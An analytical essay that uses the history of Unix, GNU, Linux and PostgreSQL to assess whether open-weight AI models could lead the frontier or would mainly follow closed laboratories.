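# Open-source software history as evidence on whether open AI models can lead the frontier

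## What it means for open software to lead

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute under an open licence. Source code is the text that programmers write, which a program called a compiler translates into instructions that a computer runs. Companies that sell proprietary (closed) software usually ship only the instructions. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) recount in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that users in the 1950s had direct access to source code and that developers worked on it together. In the 1980s, as proprietary software spread, a free software movement formed to defend everyone's freedom to run, study, change and share programs. The movement's politics put companies off, and in 1998 people who wanted its practices without its politics founded the Open Source Initiative.

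The best-known open-source program is Linux, an operating system, which is the software that controls a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. Most web servers use it, and so do most phones, because Google built Android on it. Advocates of open AI models often cite this record. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted that open models would soon surpass closed ones, just as Linux had outperformed and replaced many closed systems (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Open-Access AI*, 2024). An essay in Fortune (2026) uses the same history to make a more modest claim, that the technology industry is built on a shared base of open software, which could be true even if open projects had never been ahead of their competitors.

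The record might also support the opposite forecast. If open software communities rarely led and mostly rebuilt what others had already made, open AI developers may also keep following closed laboratories. The record therefore bears on whether open developers would carry progress on or run out of advances to follow if closed laboratories slowed down, by choice or under legal pressure.

### Source code and model weights

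Developers train a large AI model rather than writing it line by line. They set up a network of simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of each connection until the network does its task well. The model's weights are these strengths, stored as numbers.

Training has two main stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent, for instance by rewarding good answers. Inference is running the finished model each time someone uses it.

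Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, in which they train one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). This can be very cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. But distillation needs an existing teacher, so, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, it cannot directly advance the state of the art. An open developer may use it to catch up quickly with a closed model, but not to surpass it.

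An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the developer to describe the model's architecture and supply enough code to run it. Developers usually keep the training data and full training method private. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Fully open models, such as the OLMo family from the research institute Ai2, come with weights, training data and training code.

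Weights are a poor substitute for source code. A programmer with the source code can alter any part of a program and take it in a new direction, while a developer with only the weights can fine-tune the model by training it further but cannot retrace how it was made. Nobel and colleagues compare this to working out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake. They argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. A rival with its own data and chips could train a better model from scratch, but it would have to repeat the pretraining at its own expense. A programmer who starts from someone else's source code can reuse most of the work already done.

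### First, best and most used

When people say that Linux "won", they may mean that it was first to do something, that it did it best, or that it ended up with the most users. Its history on servers, the computers that send web pages and files to other computers, shows that one of these claims can be true without the others.

Linus Torvalds modeled Linux on Unix, a system begun in 1969. Companies such as Sun already sold Unix servers when he released the Linux kernel, the core of the system, in September 1991, a date given in p3institute's *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy*.

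For some years Linux was not the best performer. In April 1999 the Linux news site LWN reported on a test by the company Mindcraft, which found Windows NT 3.7 times faster than Linux as a web server and 2.5 times faster as a file server. Microsoft had paid for the study, so Linux users had reason to doubt it. Mindcraft retested the two systems that June, with the Linux company Red Hat taking part. Windows was still 1.5 to 2.7 times faster at serving files, depending on the configuration, according to Mindcraft's *Open Benchmark*.

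A year later the order had reversed, at least on one benchmark for serving web pages. SPEC, an industry body that runs standard performance tests, scores web servers by how many simultaneous connections they can sustain at an acceptable speed. In April, SPEC (2000) listed one model of Dell server, running Windows 2000 and Microsoft's web server, at 1,598 connections. In June, another SPEC listing showed the same model reaching 4,200 with Red Hat Linux and a new web server called TUX. The two machines differed slightly in their disks and disk controllers, and the Linux software would not be available until September. Marty Pitts compared the results in *Spec.org*, an article for the news site Linux Today, and cautioned that the gap probably meant less in real use than it seemed to.

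Open software can also lead in how widely it is used. Linux runs 61.7 percent of the websites whose operating system is known, according to the July 2026 count in W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Linux for websites* (2026). It has run all 500 of the world's most powerful supercomputers since 2017, according to *Linux vs Windows*, a University of North Dakota course page. These figures are not evidence that Linux did anything before its rivals, because a free system that is good enough can spread without any technical lead.

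Linux commoditized the server market, making an established technology cheap and interchangeable, so that its sellers lost pricing power. The blogger peteridah argues in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that the largest fortunes went to companies such as Google and Amazon, which no longer had to rent an operating system on someone else's terms. Sellers of Linux itself earned less. Companies sometimes have good reason to commoditize a complement, a product whose falling price helps their own product sell. Servers sell better when operating systems are free, so a server maker may gladly fund free software. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists this motive among the reasons people support open AI models. An open model would not have to be the best one to commoditize AI models in this way. If models do become interchangeable, competition will move to the context that applications feed into them,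 according to an O'Reilly article.

To lead, here, means to reach a capability or level of performance before any closed rival. Popularity is the wrong measure for judging who would carry progress on. The frontier is the best performance anyone has reached at a given date. The public frontier counts only released systems, which matters because AI companies also use systems internally that outsiders never see. The lag is the time between a closed system reaching a level and an open one matching it. For advanced open-weight models, it is currently several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

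A short lag is easy to misread because it can have different causes. If open models reached every new level exactly six months after closed ones, their developers might be doing their own research but have started later or with fewer chips. If the closed laboratories then stopped, these developers would catch up in six months and keep advancing. But open developers might instead be distilling closed models and waiting for the leaders to show which methods work, in which case they would catch up and then slow down sharply. Benchmark scores from before the halt would look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out where the followers' improvements came from. Software history is useful here mainly because it offers many completed cases in which researchers can check this.

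### Licence, labour and money

The word "open", like "won", needs careful use. It can describe a project's licence, how people work on it, or who funds it, and projects combine these in surprising ways.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) lists ten criteria for open-source software. Anyone must be free to redistribute the program and build on it for any purpose, and the source code must be published in the form a programmer would choose to edit. The licences of several well-known AI models don't meet these criteria. Llama 3.2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, requires a separate agreement from inference services with revenue above $20 million, according to Lambert. DeepSeek, by contrast, uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model.

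Even a permissive licence on a model's weights does not cover the training data. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to release the parameters, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release all the data, and Paris and colleagues note that some critics consider this too lenient.

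The familiar way for an outsider to contribute to a project is to improve the code and offer the change back, which programmers call a pull request. An outsider can also copy the whole project and develop it independently, which they call a fork. An open licence guarantees the right to fork, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept help. The database engine SQLite, for example, is in the public domain, so anyone may copy, change or sell it. Its developers nonetheless describe it as "open-source" but "not open-contribution", and explain on its copyright page that they do not take patches from strangers on the internet.

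Android is a less extreme case. Google publishes most of the code under the permissive Apache licence, and outsiders may propose changes, which the company's reviewers can accept or decline. But Google has long developed core parts of each new version in private, as the Android Open Source Project's *AOSP frequently asked questions (FAQ)* explains. Android Authority reported in March 2025 that the company was about to move the remaining work to internal branches, but would continue to publish source code with each release.

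Open-source projects are funded and staffed in different ways. One company, Hwaci, employs all of SQLite's developers, and Google provides the engineers for Android. Volunteers and universities have contributed their time to other projects, and many projects draw on all of these sources at once. Red Hat developed the TUX web server and, according to its announcement, worked with Dell and the open-source community to configure the machines for the record. The TUX record is fair evidence that software under an open licence can outperform closed software, but much weaker evidence about what unpaid communities can do, because two companies with something to sell backed the work.

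### What a precedent can show

A precedent from software might help estimate how likely open AI models are to lead, explain how they could, or show only that it is possible. People who cite Linux as a precedent seldom say which they mean.

The base rate here is the share of open projects that came to lead, out of all those that might have. It cannot be estimated from famous successes, since people remember them because they succeeded. Counting every project does not work either, because most are tiny and it would be absurd to treat them all as failures to reach the frontier. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, sampled about 1.4 million software repositories (project folders) from the hosting site GitHub. The median repository had 24 commits, or recorded changes, while the mean was 1,464. A usable base rate has to come from projects that were seriously trying to compete. Applying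 it to AI also requires an argument that a company training an open-weight model is comparable to those projects.

An explanation of why open software projects did well or badly applies to AI only where the same causes are present. The classic explanation for the success of open software is that users improve what they use. Intel and AMD, for example, maintain the parts of Linux that support their own chips, and everyone else who runs Linux on those chips benefits.

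Ye and Zhou looked for the same pattern in about 1.4 million AI model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found little of it. Only 1.09 percent of the people who contributed changes to organisations' models were outsiders, and the rest belonged to the organisation or worked for Hugging Face. An earlier study of company-owned open software credited outsiders with 56.7 percent of commits. The first figure counts people and the second counts commits, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. Bug reports were the largest category of software discussions, at 42.7 percent, while 40 percent of model discussions were about problems using the models.

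The ten practitioners whom Ye and Zhou interviewed gave reasons why open models rarely take outside contributions. Programmers cannot read a change to a file of weights line by line, as they can a change to source code. Teams cannot divide a model among themselves as they divide a program, because its layers depend too closely on one another. Testing an improvement may also take more computing power than any individual can afford. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, describes an exception called Marin, which takes outside contributions through pull requests and community review.

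This finding weakens both the optimistic and the pessimistic comparisons. Most open-weight models do not gain from outside contributors in the way Linux did, and if open software trailed because volunteers were short of money and time, that is no reason to expect Alibaba to trail. The funding arrangement may carry over least. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) presents open source as a compromise between community ideals and commercial strategy that worked well for many kinds of software but is breaking down for the largest AI models because they cost so much to train.

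A single precedent can show that something is possible, even if neither the frequency of such cases nor the mechanism behind them carries over from software to AI. The TUX result shows that open software can have the best performance, but not how often this happens or how long such a lead lasts. Nobel and colleagues say it is "uncertain" how many of open source's achievements AI developers should expect to repeat. Zuckerberg's prediction needs stronger evidence, either a record of open projects regularly overtaking closed ones or a cause of Linux's success that would also apply when the product is a file of model weights.

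## Unix, GNU and Linux, 1969 to 1998

Linux began as a rewrite of Unix, an operating system whose design was then about twenty years old. The telephone company AT&T owned Unix but had let universities have the source code, which allowed them to write a good deal of the Unix that companies were selling by the mid-1980s. Linux was therefore not simply an open project copying a closed one.

### How universities helped build Unix

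Unix started in 1969 at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, which was pulling out of a large, overdue operating-system project called Multics. Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and a few colleagues wanted to keep the kind of interactive computing that Multics had given them. They asked for a large machine, but management refused. Ritchie (1980) concedes in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System* that their proposal was too vague, and too expensive for so few people. Thompson instead built the first version on a little-used PDP-7 computer. In 1970 the group obtained about $65,000 for a newer machine, the PDP-11, by promising a system for editing text. The following year, three typists from the patent department were using it to prepare patent applications.

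Many of the ideas in Unix came from earlier systems. Its convenient way of sending a program's output to a file came from Multics. Unix creates a new process and chooses which program it runs in separate steps, as a system at the University of California, Berkeley, already did. In 1972 Ritchie's group added the pipe, which feeds one program's output into the next. The pipe had a close precedent at Dartmouth College, although the group didn't know about it. Unix was new in letting users chain together the ordinary commands they used every day, without special programming. In 1973 the group rewrote the kernel in C, a language they had developed themselves. Ritchie credits much of Unix's success to the use of a high-level language, which makes code easier to read, change and move to other machines.

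Thompson and Ritchie presented Unix at a conference in November 1973, and by January Berkeley had a copy. According to Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, AT&T charged universities $150 to $800 and let them modify the system as long as they kept the changes inside their laboratories. Ritchie recalled in Salon (2000) that people who wanted to work on Unix could usually get the source code one way or another. When Berkeley's machine kept crashing, Thompson diagnosed the fault from New Jersey over a telephone line. McKusick (1999), one of the developers of Berkeley Unix, tells this story in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* and credits such help with the rapid improvement of Berkeley's software.

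Bill Joy, a Berkeley graduate student, assembled the first Berkeley Software Distribution (BSD) in 1977 and sent out about thirty free copies. It was a set of additions to Unix, including a text editor that Joy and a fellow student had developed from one written in London. Berkeley then bought a VAX, a larger computer. AT&T's version of Unix for the VAX could not use virtual memory, which lets programs use more memory than the machine has by moving data to and from disk. Joy and another student, Ozalp Babaoglu, added virtual memory support, and in December 1979 Joy began shipping a complete operating system, 3BSD.

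Around this time AT&T put a group focused on stable commercial versions in charge of new Unix releases. The Bell Labs researchers could no longer collect improvements from other laboratories and pass them on, and Berkeley took over. The US military research agency DARPA, which wanted its research centres to share one operating system, began funding Berkeley's work in April 1980 and later granted a second contract worth almost five times as much as the first. This work produced 4.2BSD, released in August 1983, which had a much faster file system and support for TCP/IP, the protocols the internet runs on. AT&T's commercial release, System V, had neither, and McKusick reports that most companies selling Unix machines shipped 4.2BSD instead. They usually switched back a few years later, after System V incorporated Berkeley's improvements.

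For those few years AT&T's own product trailed a version that outsiders had developed from its source code. But until 1989 everyone who received Berkeley Unix also needed a source licence from AT&T, so this is not quite a case of open-source software leading. Volunteers did not do most of the work, either. DARPA paid for staff and set the goals with a steering committee of researchers. The episode is better evidence that a small, funded group with access to the source code can continue the research when the owner turns to selling the product.

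Berkeley then set out to remove AT&T's code. In June 1989 it released its networking software under a licence that let anyone redistribute it. Keith Bostic, one of the Berkeley developers, then asked programmers on the internet to rewrite the Unix utilities using only their published descriptions. Contributors received only a credit in a list of names, yet within 18 months they had replaced nearly all the important utilities. Bostic, McKusick and Mike Karels went through the kernel file by file, and in June 1991 Berkeley released everything except six files that still contained AT&T code. Bill Jolitz wrote replacements for those within six months and put a complete system for personal computers on the internet.

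An AT&T subsidiary sued a company selling a version of the Berkeley system, and then sued the university. The January 1994 settlement removed three of the system's 18,000 files. The dispute took place while Linux was gaining its first users, and it may well have helped Linux by making the Berkeley system look legally risky.

### GNU and Linux rebuild it

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, had a different reason for rewriting Unix. He objected to software that users could not share or change. In September 1983 he announced that he would write a complete free system compatible with Unix, called GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix", and he started work the following January. According to the GNU Project's *Overview of the GNU System*, the project chose Unix because its design was already known to work on different machines and its users could switch to GNU easily.

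Stallman expected a third benefit, which was easier coordination. In *Initial Announcement* (1983), he wrote that part-time work by scattered programmers would normally be very hard to coordinate because the pieces would not fit together. But Unix had already defined most of the interfaces, meaning the ways its programs exchange data and call on one another. A replacement for a Unix utility that worked with the rest of Unix would probably work with the rest of GNU.

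The GNU developers therefore worked on ordinary Unix computers and replaced the components one at a time, so each new program had a working system around it from the start. They kept a list of the missing pieces and used it to recruit people. They also improved on the originals by avoiding arbitrary limits on file size and line length, and by using memory freely because they expected computers to have more of it by the time GNU was finished. Stallman says in *The GNU Project* that many GNU programs became faster and more reliable than their Unix counterparts as a result.

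By 1990 GNU lacked only a kernel, and for this the project chose a different design from Unix's. Unix has a monolithic kernel, one large program that handles jobs such as managing files. The GNU kernel, the Hurd, was to be a collection of separate programs that handled these jobs, running on top of Mach, a microkernel that does very little itself. The developers first had to wait for Mach's owners to release it as free software. They then found that programs which constantly send each other messages are very hard to debug. Stallman's history still describes the Hurd as unsuitable for production use.

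Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, filled the gap with a more old-fashioned design. He began in April 1991 by experimenting with the Intel 386 processor in his personal computer. *Linux's History* (Torvalds, 1992) collects his messages from the period. In July he asked where he could find POSIX, the written standard for Unix-like systems, and later complained that it cost money. On 25 August he announced a free operating system, "just a hobby, won't be big and professional like gnu". It resembled Minix, a small Unix-like system that the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum had written for teaching. Linux contained no Minix code, but Torvalds compiled it on Minix until about version 0.11, in December. He ran GNU's compiler and command interpreter on Linux from the beginning, and in 1992 he released it under GNU's licence, which allows anyone to change and sell the software as long as they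 pass on the source code and the same freedoms.

Linux's design contained little that was new. Torvalds made good use of the 386's features, and he liked to point out that his file system could serve several programs at once, while Minix's could not. Early in 1992 Tanenbaum told him publicly that the debate among operating-system designers was over and microkernels had won. He called Linux "a giant step back into the 1970s", in a message reproduced by LINFO, a Linux information site. Torvalds thought microkernels were experimental, complicated and slow. Choosing a design that people already understood probably helped him produce a usable kernel within months, while the Hurd's developers struggled for years, partly because they had to wait for Mach.

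Linux then grew very quickly. Microsoft's *Halloween Document II* (1998), an internal analysis that became public, listed 10,000 lines of code and one user in 1991, 170,000 lines and 100,000 users in 1994, and 1.5 million lines and 7.5 million users in 1998. The user numbers are rough, since anyone could copy the system without telling anybody, and other estimates for 1998 ranged from 5 to 10 million.

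### Why the method worked

The known specification mattered first because it let contributors check their own work. If a GNU program ran properly on Unix and failed on Linux, something was probably wrong with Linux. Torvalds used the GNU compiler as such a test. The compiler ran on version 0.02 but could not compile itself, and he traced this to a fault in the code that holds disk data in memory. It could compile itself on version 0.03, a few weeks later. Nobody had to decide what the kernel should do in such cases, because existing programs already depended on specific behavior.

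Contributors also needed machines of their own. In 1974 three Berkeley departments had to share one computer and could run Unix for only eight hours a day. By 1991 a student could own a personal computer that could compile and run a Unix-like kernel, and could send the source code to other students over the internet. Anyone who installed Linux also installed the tools for changing it, so every user was a potential developer. Users also had needs that Torvalds did not. Early Linux required four megabytes of memory to compile programs, and some people had only two. They kept failing to compile the kernel, so just before Christmas 1991 Torvalds added paging, which moves data from memory to disk.

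Much of the work could be done in small, separate pieces. The clearest example is the device driver, the code that lets a kernel operate a particular disk, printer or network card. People usually wrote drivers for equipment they owned without having to understand the rest of the kernel, and a mistake mostly affected others with the same equipment. Microsoft's analysis quotes an employee who thought anyone with the right book could write a Linux driver in two days, which he considered impossible on Windows NT.

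Large programming teams usually struggle because their members have to keep one another informed. Fred Brooks, who managed development of a major IBM operating system, observed that adding people to a late project makes it later. If everyone on a team of *n* people must coordinate with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A team of ten has 45 pairs, and a team of a hundred has 4,950.

The programmer Eric Raymond argued in a 1997 essay, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, that debugging largely avoids this problem. People looking for bugs need to talk to whoever coordinates the work, but not to each other, so a hundred testers need only about a hundred lines of communication. Their different machines and habits also expose faults that a small team would never see. Torvalds told Raymond that finding a problem was harder than understanding it. His frequent releases, sometimes more than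 one a day, kept testers from wasting time on bugs that someone had already fixed.

Some evidence suggests this worked. When attackers began crashing computers with a technique called Teardrop, Linux developers had a fix in less than 24 hours, and the internet provider UUNET installed it on its machines within a day of the first public attack.

An earlier case comes from Berkeley, which had taken its TCP/IP code from an early version by the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). In 1985 BBN wanted Berkeley to adopt its finished version, but Karels preferred to keep Berkeley's, partly because thousands of users had already tested and improved it. DARPA gave both to an outside laboratory, which found that BBN's code handled congestion better and Berkeley's was more efficient. The stress tests decided the matter, because BBN's code crashed under some of them and Berkeley's passed them all.

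When many people work in parallel, someone still has to choose among the results. Torvalds had the final say over the kernel and delegated large areas of it to developers he trusted. Several people might attempt the same component, and he would pick one version to refine. Developers probably rewrote the Linux networking code three times. A company would have had to pay for the discarded attempts, but the volunteers wrote them without pay. After version 1.0, in March 1994, the project kept separate stable and experimental series so that people could try changes without breaking the version others relied on.

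This selection could not speed up the way debugging could. By mid-1998 Torvalds had a backlog of changes, and the experimental series that began in September 1996 had gone through more than 100 versions without producing a new stable release. Raymond replied that Torvalds could have released one that spring but had higher standards than Microsoft. He may have been right about the standards, but Brooks would also have predicted the backlog, because the maintainer has to check each change against all the others.

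### Microsoft's tail-lights argument

The other Microsoft memorandum is more important for this question. Vinod Valloppillil wrote it in August 1998 for colleagues who needed to know how strong their competitor was, which makes it useful evidence. Raymond recounts in *The Halloween Documents* that an anonymous source leaked it to him that October. He published it with his own comments over the Halloween weekend, hence its name, *Halloween I*. Microsoft confirmed that it was genuine but called it an engineering study rather than policy.

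He accepted that open-source software had reached commercial quality and that Linux threatened Microsoft's server business, though he thought the evidence for the quality of the code was mostly anecdotal. Raymond answered with *Fuzz Revisited*, a study in which researchers fed random input to Unix utilities to see how many would fail. Between 15 and 43 percent failed on commercial versions of Unix, compared with 9 percent of the utilities supplied with Linux and 7 percent of GNU's, so the copies were already more reliable than the originals.

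Valloppillil attributed this success to the developers having an existing system to copy. In his view, a large, scattered group needs a shared direction, and "recreate UNIX" is much easier to pass on than "make a good operating system". The developers had also used Unix for years, so they knew which parts of it worked and could settle design questions without much argument. For example, they did not dispute which commands a text editor should have, since they all used vi, which Joy had written at Berkeley. A company that builds something new depends on strong leaders for this direction. Valloppillil thought an existing product could take the leader's place, and compared following one to driving at night by "chasing tail lights".

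Valloppillil expected that once open projects caught up with the software they were following, they would need a massive amount of management to go any further. He believed Linux had already caught up with Unix in many respects, which made this perhaps the most interesting problem its developers now faced.

In his section on weaknesses, Valloppillil explained that he expected open-source developers to struggle with new architectures because changing how all the parts of a system fit together takes much more coordination than adding a driver, which touches only one part. Nathan Myhrvold, a senior Microsoft executive, had written that no other part of software development suffered more from Brooks's law than this integration work. Linux had avoided much of it because earlier Unix developers had already divided the system into parts. A new architecture would also make the developers' shared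 experience of Unix less valuable. Valloppillil also doubted that volunteers would do dull but necessary jobs such as power management. He quoted Raymond's admission that a crowd can test and improve a program but would find it very hard to originate one, because people need something that already runs before they can join in.

The first half of this argument, that a known target helps developers, is convincing. Stallman had made the same point 15 years earlier in arguing that GNU could succeed, so it probably reflects more than a competitor's prejudice. Bostic's volunteers could rewrite the Unix utilities separately because they had published descriptions to follow. GNU's developers finished nearly everything they copied but got stuck on the large component they redesigned. Stallman also rejects Raymond's rule that good software starts with a programmer's own need. He says the project wrote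 its command interpreter and its C library, the basic routines that other programs use, because a Unix-like system needs them.

Valloppillil's prediction about what happens after parity is much less well supported. He gives no example of an open project that caught up and then stalled, and Berkeley is a partial counterexample. Its developers moved ahead of AT&T's commercial release with a small staff and a committee that met twice a year. They needed money and clear goals, but nothing like massive management. Berkeley's success does not show that unpaid volunteers could have done the same.

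Integration is difficult for closed organisations as well. Multics users often redirected a program's output to a file, which took a clumsy sequence of commands, but nobody built in a shorter form. Ritchie suspects this was because Bell Labs wrote the input and output system while MIT wrote the shell, the program that reads users' commands, and neither group thought of changing the other's work. On Unix, Thompson controlled both parts and added a simple version in about an hour. If Ritchie is right, this kind of change depends on one person or a small group controlling all the parts involved, which is possible in an open project and not guaranteed in a company.

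Valloppillil also argued that open projects had done well on servers because the protocols there were simple and public, and that Microsoft could keep these projects out of the market by extending those protocols and developing new ones. If followers depend on seeing where a leader is going, the leader can slow them down by making its product harder to copy.

### Raymond's counterexamples

Raymond called the tail-lights argument "nonsense". He argued that an open project needs only one person with a good idea, because anyone can try something and the users decide whether to keep it. He cited Emacs, Perl and the World Wide Web as examples that nobody could have produced through hindsight, and later added Python, Beowulf and Squeak. He said little about how any of them came about, and their histories only partly support him.

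Emacs, a text editor that users can extend and reprogram while they work, is a good example of original work in an open community. Stallman, who called himself its inventor and described it as "much-imitated", developed the original in the 1970s at MIT, where programmers freely shared their code. GNU Emacs, the version most people know, is a new implementation for Unix that he began in 1984, so it followed his own earlier program. The community that produced the first Emacs was a university laboratory with salaried staff, and it broke up in 1981 when a company hired away nearly all of its programmers.

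Larry Wall created Perl in the 1980s as a language for processing text and automating routine tasks. He borrowed heavily from existing Unix tools, but the combination was his own, and it became very popular with people running early websites. Many others helped develop Perl after Wall had a working language, which fits Raymond's remark about crowds.

The Web is the most impressive of the three. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and wrote the first browser and server there. Linked documents were an old idea, but nobody had made them work across the whole internet, and he had no successful commercial product to copy. CERN put the software in the public domain in 1993, which helped the Web spread, but Berners-Lee had already invented it as a paid researcher at the laboratory.

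The additional examples are mixed. Guido van Rossum started Python at a Dutch research institute, and two NASA researchers built the first Beowulf, a cheap supercomputer made of ordinary PCs running Linux. Squeak is a poor example because it was a new version of Smalltalk, a programming system Xerox developed in the 1970s.

These cases refute the claim that open software can only imitate. They fit Raymond's statement that innovation takes one person with a good idea, and in most of them an institution paid that person's salary. But none of them involved catching up with an established closed product and then overtaking it, which is what Valloppillil doubted Linux could do. A new language can start with one author and be useful immediately, while changing the architecture of an operating system that millions of people already use requires much more agreement.

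Raymond was confident about Linux itself but offered little evidence. He wrote that its developers had "utterly demolished" the hurdle, and elsewhere mentioned their work on making the kernel run on several processors at once, which commercial versions of Unix had been able to do for years. The developers also still had other systems to learn from after matching Unix. Linuxtopia's *Linux does not include any code from the original Unix source*, an extract from a later book by Raymond, describes how they went on to adopt ideas from outside Unix, such as a way of attaching extra information to files that could imitate a feature of the Macintosh. Linux's record up to 1998 therefore cannot settle how its developers would have managed with no other systems to learn from.

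## Databases and compilers, 1973 to 2026

Linux's developers rebuilt a kind of system that companies already sold. In databases and compilers, universities did much of the original work and released their code, and companies often followed.

### Two early relational databases

A relational database keeps its data in tables. A shop might have one table of customers and another of orders, linked by a customer number in each order. Someone who wants every unpaid order from Chicago describes those rows, and the database works out how to find them. With earlier databases, programmers had to write out the path from record to record themselves. Edgar Codd, an IBM researcher, proposed the relational model in 1970, but it was unclear whether software could choose good paths quickly enough to be useful.

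IBM's laboratory in San Jose began building System R, a research database system, in 1974. According to the website *1995 SQL Reunion*, System R introduced SQL, which is still the usual language for querying databases, and showed that a relational system could process transactions well. A transaction is a set of changes that must all happen or not happen at all, such as taking money out of one bank account and adding it to another. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney became the first outside user in 1977, according to *System R*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of databases.

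At Berkeley, Michael Stonebraker, Eugene Wong and their students spent six years on Ingres, which *Communications of the ACM* describes as one of the world's first two relational databases. Berkeley gave out the source code for little more than the cost of the tape. The group devised its own query language and techniques for planning how to run queries. *Database Systems*, an overview of research in the field, reports that students trained on Ingres later started or staffed all the major database companies.

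Oracle, which became the closed commercial leader that open databases later tried to match, started by building on published research. Its founders worked from IBM's papers on relational databases and began selling a SQL database in 1979, before IBM did. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) attributes American companies' dominance of the database industry to a mixture of industrial research, government-funded academic work and commercial competition.

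### What Postgres introduced

Stonebraker co-founded a company to sell Ingres and then led a more ambitious project at Berkeley called Postgres, for "post-Ingres". DARPA, the Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation and the company ESL sponsored it, according to the documentation of PostgreSQL, its modern descendant. The team began programming in 1986 and had a demonstration version running the next year.

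Commercial databases handled a few data types, which the POSTGRES95 manual lists as numbers, character strings, money and dates. This was a problem for engineers designing computer chips, who worked with polygons. They could store each polygon's corners as numbers, but the database could not test whether two polygons overlapped, so their own program had to fetch the shapes and check. Postgres let them define a polygon type and supply a function that tested for overlap. The database then ran the function and returned only the shapes they needed.

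Searching millions of polygons quickly also requires a suitable index. Databases normally used B-trees, which keep values in sorted order. That works well for finding salaries between two figures, but rectangles on a map have no single order. Antonin Guttman, a student in Stonebraker's group, had invented the R-tree, which puts nearby shapes into nested boxes so that a search can skip any box outside the search area. Postgres let users add new kinds of index such as this one, and its query optimizer, which decides how to carry out a query, could determine when to use them.

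The optimizer also had to allow for slow functions. A database usually filters out unwanted rows before it combines tables, so that it has less data to process. But if the filter has to analyze a satellite image for every row, it may be faster to combine the tables first and analyze only the images that remain. In *Looking Back at Postgres*, Hellerstein (2019), who worked on this problem as a student, reports that Postgres was the first database to record how much computing users' functions required for this purpose. PostgreSQL's developers later switched the feature off because few people needed it.

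Companies took up the main idea of Postgres, which was to let users run their own code inside the database. Stonebraker and several colleagues founded Illustra in 1992 to sell a version of Postgres, and the database company Informix bought it for an estimated $400 million. Oracle responded by warning customers that running their own code inside a database could be dangerous. The warning had some merit, because the Postgres researchers had given little thought to security. All the major vendors now support user-defined functions, with better protection against crashes. Google's MapReduce system, which open-source developers later copied, also ran users' code over stored data, and Hellerstein regards it as a return to the Postgres approach.

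Postgres is therefore a fairly clear case of open software leading, at least in extensible data types. Hellerstein wrote his account for a book honoring Stonebraker, so it may be generous, but he does not claim that Postgres was ahead in everything. IBM and another research group were working on automatic rules at the same time. Postgres was a research system not intended for production use, and it was never especially fast. It led in features, but commercial products were much better at handling large numbers of transactions reliably.

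### What the volunteers took over

As the university project wound down, two students, Andrew Yu and Jolly Chen, replaced its query language with a version of SQL. The developers appealed to the open-source community for help in 1996, and the new recruits spent much of their time cleaning up the code. *PostgreSQL*, a presentation on the project's history, calls the code "almost unreadable" by then, while Hellerstein says it had "excellent bones". Both may be right. The overall structure has changed little since 1991, but one part of the code from that time contained a comment advising programmers to go home and watch horror movies rather than try to alter it.

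The volunteers' most important change was to abandon one of the original project's most unusual ideas, its alternative to the write-ahead log. Most commercial databases used such a log, a technique pioneered at IBM and the computer company Tandem. The database records each change in the log before altering the main data, and after a crash it uses the log to repair anything left half finished. Stonebraker thought this was too complicated for something so critical, so Postgres kept every old version of a record and marked each one with the transaction that had created it. Recovery was simple, and users could query the data as it had been at an earlier date.

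PostgreSQL's developers gradually removed these "time travel" queries and added a write-ahead log. They still kept multiple versions of each record, but used them to give each transaction a consistent snapshot of the data while others were changing it, an approach Oracle also used. Mike Olson, a former member of the Berkeley team, had offered them a different storage system with its own recovery method. They declined because one developer badly wanted to build the snapshot system and was willing to do the work.

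This history fits Vinod Valloppillil's tail-lights argument better than Linux's does. University researchers designed the architecture, and volunteers then improved it for decades, partly by adopting SQL, logging and snapshots from commercial systems. The volunteers also rewrote the optimizer and the indexes, so they did not need a commercial leader for everything. But Hellerstein's account describes no later change of direction comparable to the move from Ingres to Postgres.

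Closed companies used the open code to get ahead in another area, parallel databases, which divide a large query among many machines. A single PostgreSQL server could not easily do this. Netezza, founded in 1999, and Greenplum, founded in 2003, each developed a parallel database from PostgreSQL's code. They could keep their changes private because PostgreSQL's licence does not require companies to publish them. ParAccel did the same, and Amazon built Redshift on ParAccel's technology. Greenplum's owner released its code in 2015, and Citus, a parallel extension for PostgreSQL, became open source by 2016. Users of open-source software therefore got these systems more than a decade after the first companies had set out to build them, and mainly because companies chose to release them.

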